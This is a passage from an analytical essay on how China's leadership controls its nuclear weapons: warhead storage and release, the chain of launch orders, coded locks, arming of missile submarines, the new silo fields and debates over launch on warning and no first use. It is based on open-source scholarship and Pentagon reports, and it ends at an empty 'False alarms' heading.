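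A few warheads may have a shorter journey. According to *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for missile officers cited by Wu, the missile bases hold just a few in peacetime. CASI's toolkit for American commanders also refers to a "small number". These warheads would presumably still need an order from Beijing before they reached a launch crew, but the shorter trip would leave less time to cancel it.

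Raising the alert level also makes the command system harder to destroy. The missile force has basic, reserve and rear command posts, but it staffs the reserve and rear posts only at the second and third alert levels. An alert order therefore gives the leaders more ways to order a launch than they have in peacetime, but it also increases the chance of an unauthorised one.

Wu inferred from Chinese press reports what the missile units would do next. Mobile missiles normally sit in underground shelters. If Beijing gets strategic warning, meaning signs that another country is preparing a nuclear attack, the launchers can drive to hidden positions and wait. A launch order would send them from there to their firing points. They can also stay underground during the attack and come out afterwards to fire. Cunningham cites Chinese media reports that underground training has become harsher, with real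 weapons and rationed food and water.

The system depends on receiving a warning. Wu notes that if an enemy struck without visible preparation, China would not have time to put its force back on alert, and retaliation would become less likely. China's leaders could reduce this risk by keeping missiles on constant alert, but they had not done so when Wu wrote in 2013. He concludes that they "always" rank political control above survivability. More recent American claims that some missiles go to higher readiness during exercises cast doubt on "always" but do not overturn his argument, since most of the warheads are still in storage.

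China's 2008 defence white paper says that if the country comes under a nuclear threat, the missile force will go on alert and get ready to counterattack "to deter the enemy from using nuclear weapons against China". The leaders might therefore also release warheads as a warning, hoping not to use them.

Crews of the DF-3, the mainstay of the force in the 1970s and 1980s, at first needed at least four hours to prepare a launch, because they had to raise the missile before fuelling it and then load the fuel and the oxidiser one after the other. In 1978 they cut this to two and a half hours by loading both together. The delay gave leaders time to change their minds, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Solid-fuel missiles have removed most of it, so the release of warheads is now the main delay in moving from peacetime to a missile that is ready to fire.

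### From Beijing to the launch company

Once the leadership has decided to fire, its order probably goes first to the CMC's Joint Operations Command Center and then to Rocket Force headquarters. Headquarters sends it to a missile base, the base to a brigade, the brigade to a battalion and the battalion to a launch company. In the 1967 regulations the chain ended at the battalion, and the company was added later. Cunningham says only that orders "likely" take this route, and her main textbook source predates the joint centre.

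Rocket Force headquarters can bypass intermediate levels and send the order directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a single launch company. Cunningham calls this the skip-echelon function. In war, it would let brigades receive orders from Beijing even if an attack destroyed the missile base above them, so brigade commanders would not have to decide for themselves what to do.

Skipping levels also removes officers who could question an order. A base or brigade commander who receives an order can ask for confirmation, or hesitate if something seems wrong. If the order goes straight to a launch company, those commanders may learn of it only when the missile leaves. This makes it harder for anyone to obstruct an order from the top, whether out of disloyalty or because they have noticed a mistake. The crew is still involved, but a junior officer has less information than a general and less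 standing to question Beijing.

The 2004 textbook lists radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite links for carrying orders, and the missile force probably gained its own fibre-optic network in 1999. Each nuclear brigade relies on a communications regiment for contact with headquarters. Chinese media reported in 2014 that such units were training to set up telephone, video and command links in the field within 30 minutes, and to switch to wired links when an enemy jammed the wireless ones. Brigade headquarters had four separate computer networks, one of them solely for command, so a launch order would not share a network with office work or the internet.

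If every communications link fails, officers may carry the orders to the missile units in person. This works only if a cut-off unit waits for a messenger and somebody with authority is still alive to send one.

Wu warns against treating books by Chinese officers as official policy. He argues that political leaders make nuclear strategy and the missile force only carries it out, so a military author may be giving his own opinion. His warning applies most strongly to claims about when China would use nuclear weapons. The force is a much better authority on how it passes orders to its own units. The age of the 2004 textbook is a greater problem, because the force has since been renamed the Rocket Force and has gained new missiles and hundreds of silos.

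Sources differ on how far China's conventional and nuclear missile units share command and communications systems. Cunningham thinks that they probably shared one communications system at least until the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, and that the systems have since become more separate. She adds that open sources cannot easily confirm this and that the trend could reverse. The British paper cites researchers who believe that the two kinds of unit share command infrastructure. The two views are partly compatible, because in Cunningham's account every missile base commands both kinds of brigade, and the brigades share facilities at that level.

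The overlap matters most for a brigade with both conventional and nuclear missions. A regional headquarters may direct its conventional strikes, but only the CMC can direct its nuclear ones, so the crew would have to know which chain of command an order came from and which weapon it concerned. Keeping nuclear warheads away from the brigade protects against a mix-up, but that protection ends once an alert brings them there.

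### What automation did for the leadership

China built its automated command system to transmit orders and information. Some time after 1973, the CMC and the General Staff decided that the missile force would develop such a system first and the rest of the military would adopt it later. A research institute inside the force spent the rest of the 1970s working on two basic obstacles, unreliable computers and the difficulty of entering Chinese characters into them.

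After a microcomputer relayed a commander's spoken instructions during the 1985 test launch, the missile force certified the machine and made it the building block of a wider command network. By the mid-1980s the network linked several types of computer and used some standards from an American network. Prompted by the 1991 Gulf War, the force set out to combine command, communications, intelligence and electronic warfare in one system to support combat operations. It introduced the system across all its units in about 1998. Over the next decade it adapted the system to road-mobile missiles, which took more than two years of debate and testing.

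The network strengthened central control. Before it, Beijing could give an order and then wait for a report from the base, which relied on a report from the brigade. Now a distant commander can follow launch preparations live by video and sound, consult maps, intelligence and weather data, and send instructions while the crew is working. The network did not stop units from trying to look good on paper, since reports of exercises postponed until the weather was ideal date from well after 1998. Video also shows commanders only what is on camera, and may not reveal that a well-rehearsed crew is a poor one.

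China's missile force used automation to strengthen leaders' control over launches, although military automation often raises the fear that leaders will lose control to machines. A leader who can reach a single launch company does not need to trust the base commander's judgement or give him launch authority in advance in case the telephone fails. Automation therefore let leaders make the force more likely to respond without delegating launch authority.

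Two Chinese reference works describe military command systems, and neither description includes a machine that chooses whether to launch. The military's official glossary defines the missile force's command information system as a tool that each level of command uses to direct the movements and missile use of the units below it. A 2012 encyclopaedia of the missile force lists "human-machine interaction" as a feature of command systems in general, and gives the tasks of strategic systems as gathering intelligence, providing warning, managing and displaying data, and monitoring command.

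These definitions are weak evidence about the present. They are general, the encyclopaedia is not presented as a description of China's own nuclear network, and both books are well over a decade old. The definitions also allow for software shaping the decision, since a program that gathers intelligence and arranges it on a screen influences what a leader believes is happening. But they do show that the missile force spent decades automating its command system before anyone asked China to promise human control, and that throughout that time it used the machines to pass the leadership's decisions down the chain of command.

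### Locks on the warheads

Coded locks would let China's leaders keep control of warheads after releasing them. In the 1990s, scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with technical use-controls. The United States did not help with the kind of devices it puts on its own warheads.

Cunningham concludes that China probably developed its own locks, got help from Russia, or did both. Her source for the episode is a 2001 Washington Post article by Steve Coll, and she stresses that outsiders know very little about these systems. The request shows that Chinese weapons scientists thought locks were worth having, but not that they succeeded in making them or that the military fitted them to every warhead. Her inference is reasonable, since a country that built hydrogen bombs could surely build a lock, but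 it rests on capability and motive rather than direct evidence.

Cunningham then uses this inference to argue that China's leaders strongly prefer strict control. Once China had locks, she argues, keeping warheads apart from missiles would have been redundant, yet China continued to do it even though it made the force somewhat less likely to survive a first strike. The argument works only if the locks exist and the leaders trust them. Otherwise, separate storage is China's main safeguard, and its continued use in the age of solid-fuel missiles needs no special explanation. Separate storage also protects warheads from accidents and theft better than a code does. Cunningham may well be right about the leaders' preferences, but the locks are weak evidence for them.

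The uncertainty about locks matters most in a crisis. In peacetime, storing the warheads away from the missile units protects them whether or not they have locks. At the second and third levels of alert, the warheads would be with those units, and only a lock or the crews' discipline would prevent an unauthorised launch. If there are no locks, China's system would be highly assertive in peacetime but could become delegative within days of an alert order, because crews would then hold weapons they could fire without permission.

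### If the leaders cannot give the order

China plans to retaliate after an attack, so an enemy would have reason to begin by striking the people who can order retaliation. Pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders authority to launch if an attack kills the leadership, would reduce that danger, but Cunningham found no evidence that China's leaders have adopted it.

Her finding carries less weight than it might, because outside researchers would almost certainly see the same evidence if Xi had given sealed instructions to a handful of generals. Eisenhower's advance instructions were among the American government's most closely held secrets, and the public learned the details only decades later, after officials declassified the papers. The United States has journalists who look for such secrets and laws under which they are eventually made public. China has neither, and it publishes nothing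 comparable about who may launch.

The procedures are better evidence than the silence about whether officers hold advance authority to launch. China has put effort into sending messengers to units that have lost contact, staffing reserve command posts during alerts and giving headquarters a direct line to each launch company. All three help get the leadership's order to crews that would otherwise not receive it, and there would be less need for them if officers could fire on their own authority. This suggests that the missile force trains on the assumption that an order will come from above. It does not rule out secret instructions for the worst case, since the United States also had backup communications while its commanders held advance authority.

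Submarines put more strain on that assumption, because no messenger can reach one at sea.

On land, the leadership can also try to make sure that somebody with authority survives. In October 1969, most of China's top leaders left Beijing because they expected an attack. Dispersal protects leaders but makes it harder for them to stay in contact, which they need to do if the CMC and the Party leadership must agree on a launch. If only some of them could be reached, a missile unit might receive a properly transmitted order from one survivor and be unable to tell whether the others had agreed. China has far better communications now than in 1969, when Mao was in Wuhan and Lin was in Suzhou, but it has published no rule about which leaders could act for the rest if the others could not be reached.

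## Warheads on missile submarines

A missile brigade on land can wait for its warheads to be delivered, but a submarine on patrol has to stay hidden to be safe. China's leaders therefore have to decide before it sails whether to put nuclear warheads aboard. A submarine without them deters very little, but if it carries them, its crew has complete nuclear weapons for weeks at a time with only limited radio contact with Beijing.

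Cunningham reports that Wu Riqiang, the Chinese scholar whose work on the land-based force appears above, argues that the navy cannot copy the land force's ways of communicating and handling warheads. David Logan, an American researcher, assumed that the submarines would have to sail with warheads already fitted to their missiles, so *China's Future SSBN Command and Control Structure* (Logan 2016) concentrates on who should control them. An SSBN is a nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist then working in Beijing, thought the matter was still open, and *Tides of Change* (Zhao 2018) treats arming on patrol as one choice among several, each with its own dangers.

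### Six submarines and a longer-range missile

China decided to build nuclear submarines in 1958, but its first missile submarine, commissioned in the 1980s, never went on patrol. China now has six submarines of a second type, the Type 094, based on Hainan Island in the far south. Each has 12 missile tubes.

The case for these submarines is that they might survive an attack that destroyed most of the missiles on land. Admiral Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of the CMC until 1998, estimated that fewer than 10 percent of China's land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike. In 2011 other Chinese naval experts estimated that 5 to 10 percent of weapons on land and in the air would survive, and up to 90 percent of those at sea. Zhao points out that naval experts have an interest in promoting naval weapons.

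The 90 percent figure also assumes that the submarine is hard to find. Wu (2011) concluded in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that the Type 094 was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. The two newest boats are probably quieter, but Kristensen and colleagues still expect China to keep its submarines in a "bastion" during a war, a stretch of nearby sea that its ships and aircraft can defend.

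A submarine's missile range determines where it must sail to threaten the continental United States. The older JL-2 missile flies about 7,200 kilometres, so submarines carrying it had to get past American and allied anti-submarine forces into the Pacific. The newer JL-3 has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres and can reach the north-western states from the Bohai Sea, which the Chinese mainland almost encloses, but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s.

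The new missile makes strict control somewhat easier because submarines carrying it can stay in the Bohai Sea, close to Chinese ports and protected by Chinese forces. Commanders then don't have to get messages to them in the middle of the Pacific.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead a little over 7,000 kilometres from the South China Sea into the South Pacific. China had not publicly announced a submarine missile test since 1982, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update July 10 2026* (2026). *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had also issued warnings for a second launch from the Bohai Sea, which they apparently cancelled. Beijing did not name the missile. Kristensen and colleagues think it was a JL-2 flying to its full range for the first time, while Global Times,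 a Chinese state-owned tabloid, guessed a JL-3. The distance fits a JL-2, but a JL-3 could also have flown it without using its full range.

Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* presents the launch as a step towards keeping a submarine on patrol at all times. One launch seems too little evidence for that conclusion. It showed that a crew could fire a missile on a day chosen well in advance. It did not show whether submarines carry live warheads on ordinary patrols, or whether an unexpected order would reach a submarine in wartime.

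### Getting an order to a submerged crew

Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance. Navies therefore contact submerged submarines using very low frequency radio, which penetrates some way below the surface, and even lower frequencies, which go deeper. Both need enormous transmitters and carry little information, so a headquarters can send a short coded message but cannot hold a two-way conversation with the crew.

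A submarine also risks detection when it listens for orders. Very low frequency signals reach a few tens of metres down at best, so a deeper boat has to come up or trail an antenna near the surface. Zhao notes that a submarine is generally harder to detect the deeper it goes. Checking for orders more often improves Beijing's chance of reaching the captain quickly, but it also makes the boat easier for an enemy to find. Lower frequencies ease this problem because they reach deeper. According to Wu, whom Cunningham cites, China uses the same super low frequency transmitters for its missile submarines and its attack submarines.

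Communication with submarines also works mainly in one direction. A submarine may give away its position by transmitting a reply, so Beijing might not learn whether the crew received an order. The automation that strengthened central control over the brigades on land can do much less to strengthen control over a crew that Beijing can barely contact.

The United States uses relay aircraft that trail very long antennas to reach its submarines if ground stations fail. China has no known equivalent, according to The National Interest's *China's Underwater 'Nukes'*. *The Future of China's Nuclear Missile Submarines*, also in The National Interest, describes a Chinese professor's view that such aircraft are most likely in development, and Cunningham cites Chinese publications on research into aircraft, satellites and extremely low frequency radio. This is evidence of what China wants, but very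 little public evidence shows what its navy already has. Even in 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could only presume that China was improving the system.

Sharing transmitters with attack submarines also creates a risk that the United States would unintentionally cut Beijing off from its nuclear missiles. The attack submarines would probably fight in any war between the two countries, so the United States would have ordinary military reasons to disrupt their communications. Logan therefore recommended separate command systems and facilities for the two kinds of submarine.

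As a last resort, the land force can send an officer to deliver a launch order by hand, but this would not work for a submarine whose position is secret. Cunningham thinks the lack of such a fallback may lead China's leaders to consider pre-delegating launch authority to captains.

One hint of this concern comes from an article by members of the Chinese navy's Submarine Academy on the difficulty of keeping in touch with missile submarines. They wrote that commanders must draw up war plans and contingency plans in advance to ensure "the smooth completion of the missile attack mission". Logan reads this as a sign that the navy wants to be sure its missiles can be fired, even if that raises the risk of an unauthorised launch. His reading is possible, but such plans could just as well cover where a captain should wait and when to listen again. Logan himself found little evidence that China's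 political leaders had changed their views.

### What each arrangement gives up

China could send its submarines on patrol without warheads. The patrols would still train crews, and Chinese strategists have described their nuclear submarines as "schools and labs" for the navy. This option would keep the warheads under the strictest control but give up nearly all deterrence if an enemy knew the missiles were unarmed. An enemy who did not know might still be deterred, but might also hunt the submarines as though they were armed.

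A second possibility is to load the warheads only in a crisis, which is closest to what China does on land. China would have to take warheads out to a submarine at sea or call the submarine back to port. Zhao points out that both take time and that an enemy who noticed might think China was preparing to strike first. Submarines waiting in port are also exposed to attack, including by conventional weapons, and sending them all out at the first sign of trouble could look threatening too. Some American and British experts add that crews who seldom handle armed missiles are more likely to make mistakes under pressure.

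These drawbacks matter less to China than they would to the United States. Chinese strategists have long thought a surprise nuclear attack unlikely, and submarines that stay close to home can return to port fairly quickly. Zhao advised Beijing to keep its submarines at a moderate level of alert and not to hurry into continuous patrols. This still looks like sensible advice for noisy submarines with uncertain communications, although, like the land system, it relies on leaders recognising a crisis early enough.

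China could also send armed submarines to sea with technical controls against unauthorized launch. In the American system Zhao describes, the launch keys are in a safe on board, and the crew receives the code to open it only after the president has ordered a launch. Logan recommended coded locks on the Chinese missiles themselves and a rule that several vetted crew members must act together to fire them.

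The weakness of this arrangement is the radio link. If an enemy cut communications before the code arrived, a submarine that had survived an attack, as it was built to do, could not launch its missiles. Armed patrols would also take Chinese nuclear weapons outside the country's territory for the first time, where an enemy could sink the submarine with a conventional torpedo. Beijing would then have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, against its pledge never to use them first.

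Pre-delegation solves the radio problem by giving up some of the leaders' control. The British version is the best known. If prescribed tests convince a submarine's officers that Britain has been destroyed, the captain can open a letter the prime minister wrote beforehand and act on it. Zhao notes that the letter may leave the captain some discretion.

Under this arrangement, captains would treat silence as part of the evidence that their country had been destroyed. Zhao warns that if China adopted it, an enemy who interfered with its submarine communications could raise the risk of an unauthorised launch. The arrangement would suit China especially badly because its nuclear and conventional submarines share transmitters, so captains might lose contact during a war in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

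### Whose people would hold the keys

Someone must have custody of the warheads aboard the submarines, whoever in Beijing gives the launch order. Logan set out three possibilities. The navy could control both the submarines and their missiles, the Rocket Force could take over both, or the two could share the job. Under the shared arrangement, the navy would sail the submarines, and the Rocket Force would store the warheads, choose the targets and pass on the CMC's launch order. The Rocket Force could also put its own officers aboard with sole control of the codes and keys, perhaps with biometric checks to stop a thief from using them.

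The shared arrangement would keep warhead custodians and missile crews separate on a submarine, as they are on land. The separation would be weaker, because the warheads would already be on the missiles and the two groups would live together for weeks, but a captain would still need the agreement of people outside his own service to launch. Similarly, in the Soviet navy, a launch required both the submarine's commander and its political commissar, the Party's representative on board.

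Logan thought in 2016 that China might choose this model because its leaders value political control over efficiency. He acknowledged that no country had ever split control of its missile submarines between two services in this way, and that Beijing might find it simpler to leave everything to the navy.

Navy control would make crew screening more important. Foreign accounts from the 1990s described China's vetting of nuclear personnel as little more than a political background check that apparently ignored debts, mental health, and drug or alcohol problems. Logan doubted that naval personnel had received even the screening given to the missile force. His information is old, and the navy has had a decade since then to build its own screening programme.

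### The evidence on armed patrols

American officials have given unclear accounts of Chinese patrols from the start. In 2016 the Pentagon predicted that China would probably carry out its first nuclear deterrence patrol that year, while other US defence officials suggested that patrols had already begun, possibly without warheads. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that China had begun "near-continuous" patrols in 2021.

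Kristensen and colleagues take "near-continuous" to mean that at least one submarine goes to sea intermittently. Satellite images support this interpretation. On 8 March 2026, all six submarines were in port or at the shipyard, so no Chinese missile submarine was on patrol that day, armed or not.

Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues privately that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on these patrols. No US official has said so publicly, and the researchers have found no confirmation. The officials may have intelligence that outsiders lack, but nobody else can check their anonymous claims. The term "deterrence patrol" suggests that the missiles are armed but doesn't prove it. Western military officials have also said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain try to track the submarines as if they were fully armed, but a careful navy would do that whether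 or not they were.

In July 2025, Chinese television broadcast footage of a Type 094 on patrol. A sailor said his unit would fire its missiles "without hesitation" once it received a launch order. The broadcast indicates what Beijing wants viewers to believe about the crew, and the sailor's remark places the decision with whoever sends the order, but neither establishes what was in the missile tubes.

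Kristensen and colleagues think some submarines might be armed, but they also think it unlikely that Xi, after purging so many officers, would hand warheads to the military in normal times. They add that doing so would be a significant change for the CMC. All the other established nuclear powers arm their submarines on patrol, so armed Chinese patrols are plausible, but public evidence does not show that they happen.

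### What an armed patrol would mean for delegation

If the private claims are true, China's leaders have given up physical custody of some warheads in peacetime. Whether they have also given up control depends on whether the crew needs a code from Beijing to launch. If it does, the crew has custody of the weapons but cannot launch them on its own. If it doesn't, the crew is physically able to start a nuclear war, and only orders and discipline prevent it from doing so. Neither arrangement would prove that the captain has permission to fire on his own judgement. None of these differences would be visible from outside the submarine.

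An armed patrol would still be evidence that Beijing is willing to loosen central custody. Its leaders would have accepted more risk from their own officers to have a force that could survive an attack, which they have generally refused to do on land. Pressure to accept that risk may grow as the fleet does. Logan (2023), in *China's Sea-Based Nuclear Deterrent*, argues that the submarines may create operational and bureaucratic pressure for a more forward-leaning nuclear strategy, but could also make leaders less afraid that they must use their weapons quickly or lose them.

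None of this delegates the launch decision to machines. A coded lock enforces a decision that people have made, and a missile submarine needs a large crew to sail it and fire its weapons. A device that released the codes by itself after a long silence from Beijing would be different, because the choice to launch would then depend on whether a radio signal had arrived. There is no public evidence that China has built one. China has a stronger reason to want such a device at sea than on land, because messengers cannot reach a submarine on patrol, but the lack of contact also makes a false alarm harder to correct, whether a captain or a program is interpreting the silence.

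## Loaded silos and launch on warning of attack

Central storage of warheads suits a country that is willing to wait before retaliating. Launching on warning, which the Chinese call early warning counterstrike, means firing after sensors detect the enemy's missiles but before they land. If China adopts this policy, it will have to keep warheads on some of its missiles, at least in a crisis, and its leaders will have to judge within minutes whether an attack is under way.

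### Three fields of silos

Since March 2020 China has been building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin, with the silos in each field roughly three kilometres apart. China is also adding 30 silos in the mountains for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile that previously had 18 silos. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

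Beijing has barely acknowledged this work. In 2026 a documentary for the Chinese military's 99th anniversary featured Cui Daohu, a senior sergeant who had helped build silos, which he called "houses for missiles". He spoke of constant questions about whether the work would finish on time. Geekweek's Polish article *Prawie 3000 km² i setki silosów. Tak Chiny rozbudowują nuklearne odstraszanie* describes this as a new kind of disclosure because it came from a source connected with the authorities.

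In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) attributes the expansion to a change in China's main adversary. China built its 1980s force to strike back at Soviet cities, and it could hardly retaliate against the United States. After 2011, its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat and worried that American weapons and missile defences could leave them without a reliable way to hit back. Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

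Silos are vulnerable to a first strike because they cannot move and satellites can find them. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, includes a model of an American first strike on China. Even if China filled all its new silos with armed missiles, the model predicts that no more than two or three intercontinental missiles would survive unless China could launch while under attack.

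This result depends heavily on how many weapons the United States commits and how accurate they are. Even empty silos may have some value, because an attacker who does not know which of the 320 hold missiles has to aim at all of them. But the model shows why many analysts connect the silos with launching on warning, since a missile in a known, fixed place may be usable only if it is launched before the attack arrives.

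### The Pentagon's evidence

The U.S. Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, gives the fullest official account of China's progress. The Pentagon released it in December 2025, and it was still the latest edition in mid-November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Most of it concerns 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't cover what China has done since.

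The Pentagon judges that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 of the new silos with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class. A year earlier it had said only that China had loaded at least some of them. It thinks these missiles are "very likely" meant to support an early warning counterstrike.

China's warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket engine. The Pentagon says they can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and send an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China probably added two of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think this brought the total to five, but CSIS counts three. Large ground radars can then detect the missiles from thousands of kilometres away and check the satellite warning.

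In December 2024 the Rocket Force fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. Liang (2026) points out in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023. The 2024 salvo is good evidence that crews can fire several silo missiles rapidly. However, a crew that fires on a planned date does not have to recognise a real attack, wait for the leadership to decide, or handle a live warhead. The test therefore left the warning and decision steps of a launch largely untried.

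Two other American studies reach similar conclusions. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has put in place all three elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture, including warning systems that can track an incoming strike and nuclear forces on alert. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that China is likely adopting the posture. Neither study is fully independent of the US government, whose assessment it supports, because Logan and Saunders wrote for a Pentagon agency and Livermore is a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

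Kristensen and colleagues doubt that China's silos and sensors settle whether it plans to launch on warning. China might instead want them so that it can disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis. The sensors might also serve a future missile defence system. China has had DF-5 missiles in silos since the early 1980s and has long intended to arm them in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them, so some of the apparent change is an old plan on a much larger scale.

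*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and command chain are better guides to its doctrine than its growing number of warheads. The number is a poorer guide because China could build a thousand warheads and still plan to retaliate days after an attack. Sensors are a better one because a country that intends to wait has less need for a satellite that reports a launch within 90 seconds. Even so, being able to launch on warning does not show that China's leaders have decided to do it.

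### How many minutes are left

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and a missile from a submarine can arrive much sooner. In that time, satellites must detect the launch, the alert must reach a command centre, leaders must decide whether to fire back, the order must reach the crews, and the missiles must leave their silos and get clear.

The table uses the slower end of the Pentagon's range for the first two. No official Chinese figures exist for the other two, so the table assumes three minutes to send and verify the order and five to launch. The submarine missile's flight time is also an assumption, because it depends on where the submarine is.

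| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection and alert | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Sending and verifying the order | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Launching and getting clear | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

These results are generous. The Pentagon does not make clear whether its three to four minutes start at the enemy's launch or at detection. If they start at detection, both totals would fall by another minute and a half. A 20-minute flight, at the short end of the usual range for an intercontinental missile, would leave eight minutes. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, assumed 20 to 30 minutes of flight and concluded that China's leaders would have about 15 minutes at most. The author thought no national leader should want to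 be in that position.

Waiting for radar confirmation uses up much of the time. An intercontinental missile that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes averages about 330 kilometres a minute. If a radar first detects the warheads 4,000 kilometres away, they are roughly 12 minutes from landing. Sending the order and launching take eight minutes, which leaves the leaders four minutes to decide. At 3,000 kilometres they have one. These figures are rough, because a missile's speed varies along its flight path and the real range of the radars is not public. Even so, leaders have the 18 minutes in the table only if they start deliberating, and are prepared to decide, on satellite warning alone.

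The leaders also have to be awake, reachable and briefed. If several of them must agree to a launch, each additional person takes time to find. Finding them could take less time in a crisis, because they might already be together in a command post. They could also send a preparatory order, which Kristensen and colleagues list as a stage before the formal launch order, so that crews could get ready while the leaders were still deciding.

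A missile can be launched on warning only if its warhead is already fitted when the alarm sounds. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about 30 minutes, so a warhead sent from the central depot would arrive far too late if the train took two days. A warhead from a regional store a few hours away would also be too late. Even one kept underground beside the silos would probably not be ready in time, because technicians would still have to open the silo and fit it.

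Launch on warning need not mean keeping missiles armed all year round. China could store the warheads for its silos nearby and install them once the CMC raises the alert level, which would suit its strategists' long-standing view that a nuclear attack would follow a period of tension. The custody system would then work as before except in a crisis. But installing warheads on more than 100 missiles takes time and people, and an adversary might notice.

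### Whether the silos hold warheads

The Pentagon claims that China has loaded missiles into the silos, but its 2025 report does not say that those missiles carry warheads. Much of the public argument does not distinguish between loading a missile and arming it, although a missile can sit in a silo for years without a warhead.

Even the claim that missiles have been loaded lacks public confirmation. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading at any of the three fields in images from several commercial satellite companies. In April and May 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but the covers were too low for loading a missile, and the researchers link them to repairs to the silo lids. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. Commercial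 satellites pass over at intervals, so they could have missed the work, although they would have had to miss more than 100 loading operations.

The Pentagon also estimates that China has 550 intercontinental missile launchers but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers have no missile. This is consistent with China having filled perhaps a third of the new silos and still producing missiles for the rest.

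The evidence for warheads in the silos is the FAS estimate, which matches the Pentagon's total only by assigning the silos up to 160 warheads. The FAS researchers describe these as warheads that China has produced for missiles still entering service. The warheads could be anywhere, including the central depot. If slightly more than 100 silos hold a missile with one warhead each, some of the 160 have no missile yet.

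FAS estimates that about 34 warheads are on launchers, including submarines. If that figure is right and more than 100 silos are loaded, at least about two-thirds of the missiles in them have no warhead fitted. CSIS likewise treats silo missiles with warheads already fitted as a departure from China's current posture in its model. In the announcement of a 2026 seminar, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security described the possible adoption of prompt launch as "a major departure" from China's decades-long storage policy.

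Most of the silo warheads, if they exist, are therefore probably in storage, though this conclusion depends on the uncertain figure of 34. The Pentagon also said in its 2024 edition that China keeps some units at heightened readiness. Drills in which a battalion stands ready to launch quickly do not show whether the missiles are armed. A few armed silos among more than a hundred would be enough for a small launch on warning and very hard for an outsider to detect.

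### Does it fit the no-first-use pledge?

Chinese specialists have argued for years over whether launching on warning would break the no-first-use pledge. The answer depends on whether an enemy "uses" its weapons when it launches them or when they explode. A 2013 strategy textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science held that China could fire once it had confirmed that nuclear missiles were on their way, before they exploded, and that doing so would be consistent with the pledge. It also argued that firing early would spare Chinese forces heavier losses.

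The objection to launch on warning is that nobody can be certain what is coming until it lands. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, China might detect incoming missiles without knowing whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads, or whether they are aimed at its nuclear weapons or at other military targets next to them. If China fired and the incoming warheads proved to be conventional, it would have started the nuclear war. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) goes further and gives launch on warning as an example of a first-use posture, which American capabilities might push China into adopting.

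The textbook's position is coherent only if confirmation of an attack is reliable, which is the point in dispute. If the alarm were false, a permitted launch would become a violation, and the leaders would learn this only afterwards. A promise to retaliate after a nuclear explosion avoids this problem because an explosion on Chinese soil is hard to mistake.

According to Kristensen and colleagues, some Chinese officials have told Western researchers in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. That would make the Carnegie author's uncertainty about warheads matter less, but it would be a large exception to China's no-first-use pledge. The Livermore researchers think that China still keeps to no first use in doctrine and operations, even as it moves towards launching on warning, but that its leaders would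 probably consider abandoning the pledge if they faced an existential threat.

Beijing's official statements don't resolve the question. On 27 November 2025 the government published a white paper on arms control, its first comprehensive statement on the subject since researchers discovered the silo fields in 2021. In it, the government repeated its no-first-use pledge and said that China was improving its "strategic early warning", command and control, missile penetration, "rapid response" and the survivability of its forces. According to Liang, the government presented these improvements as a reply to American missile defences and nuclear war-fighting capabilities.

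This was a public admission that China wants earlier warning and faster forces. But the government did not say whether "rapid response" means firing before or after an enemy warhead explodes, which is the difference between the old posture and the new one. It also did not explain the reasons for the changes or officially acknowledge the buildup. Liang also notes that the wording does not confirm the Pentagon's claim about early warning counterstrike. The wording would suit a government that wanted to keep both options or one that had not yet chosen.

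In a report to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in April 2026, China said that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and would mount a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". In ordinary English, a country has not suffered an attack while the missiles are still in flight. But China has used much the same language for years, and its drafters had good reason to avoid the dispute among Chinese strategists over launch on warning, so the wording is unlikely to settle it.

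### False alarms

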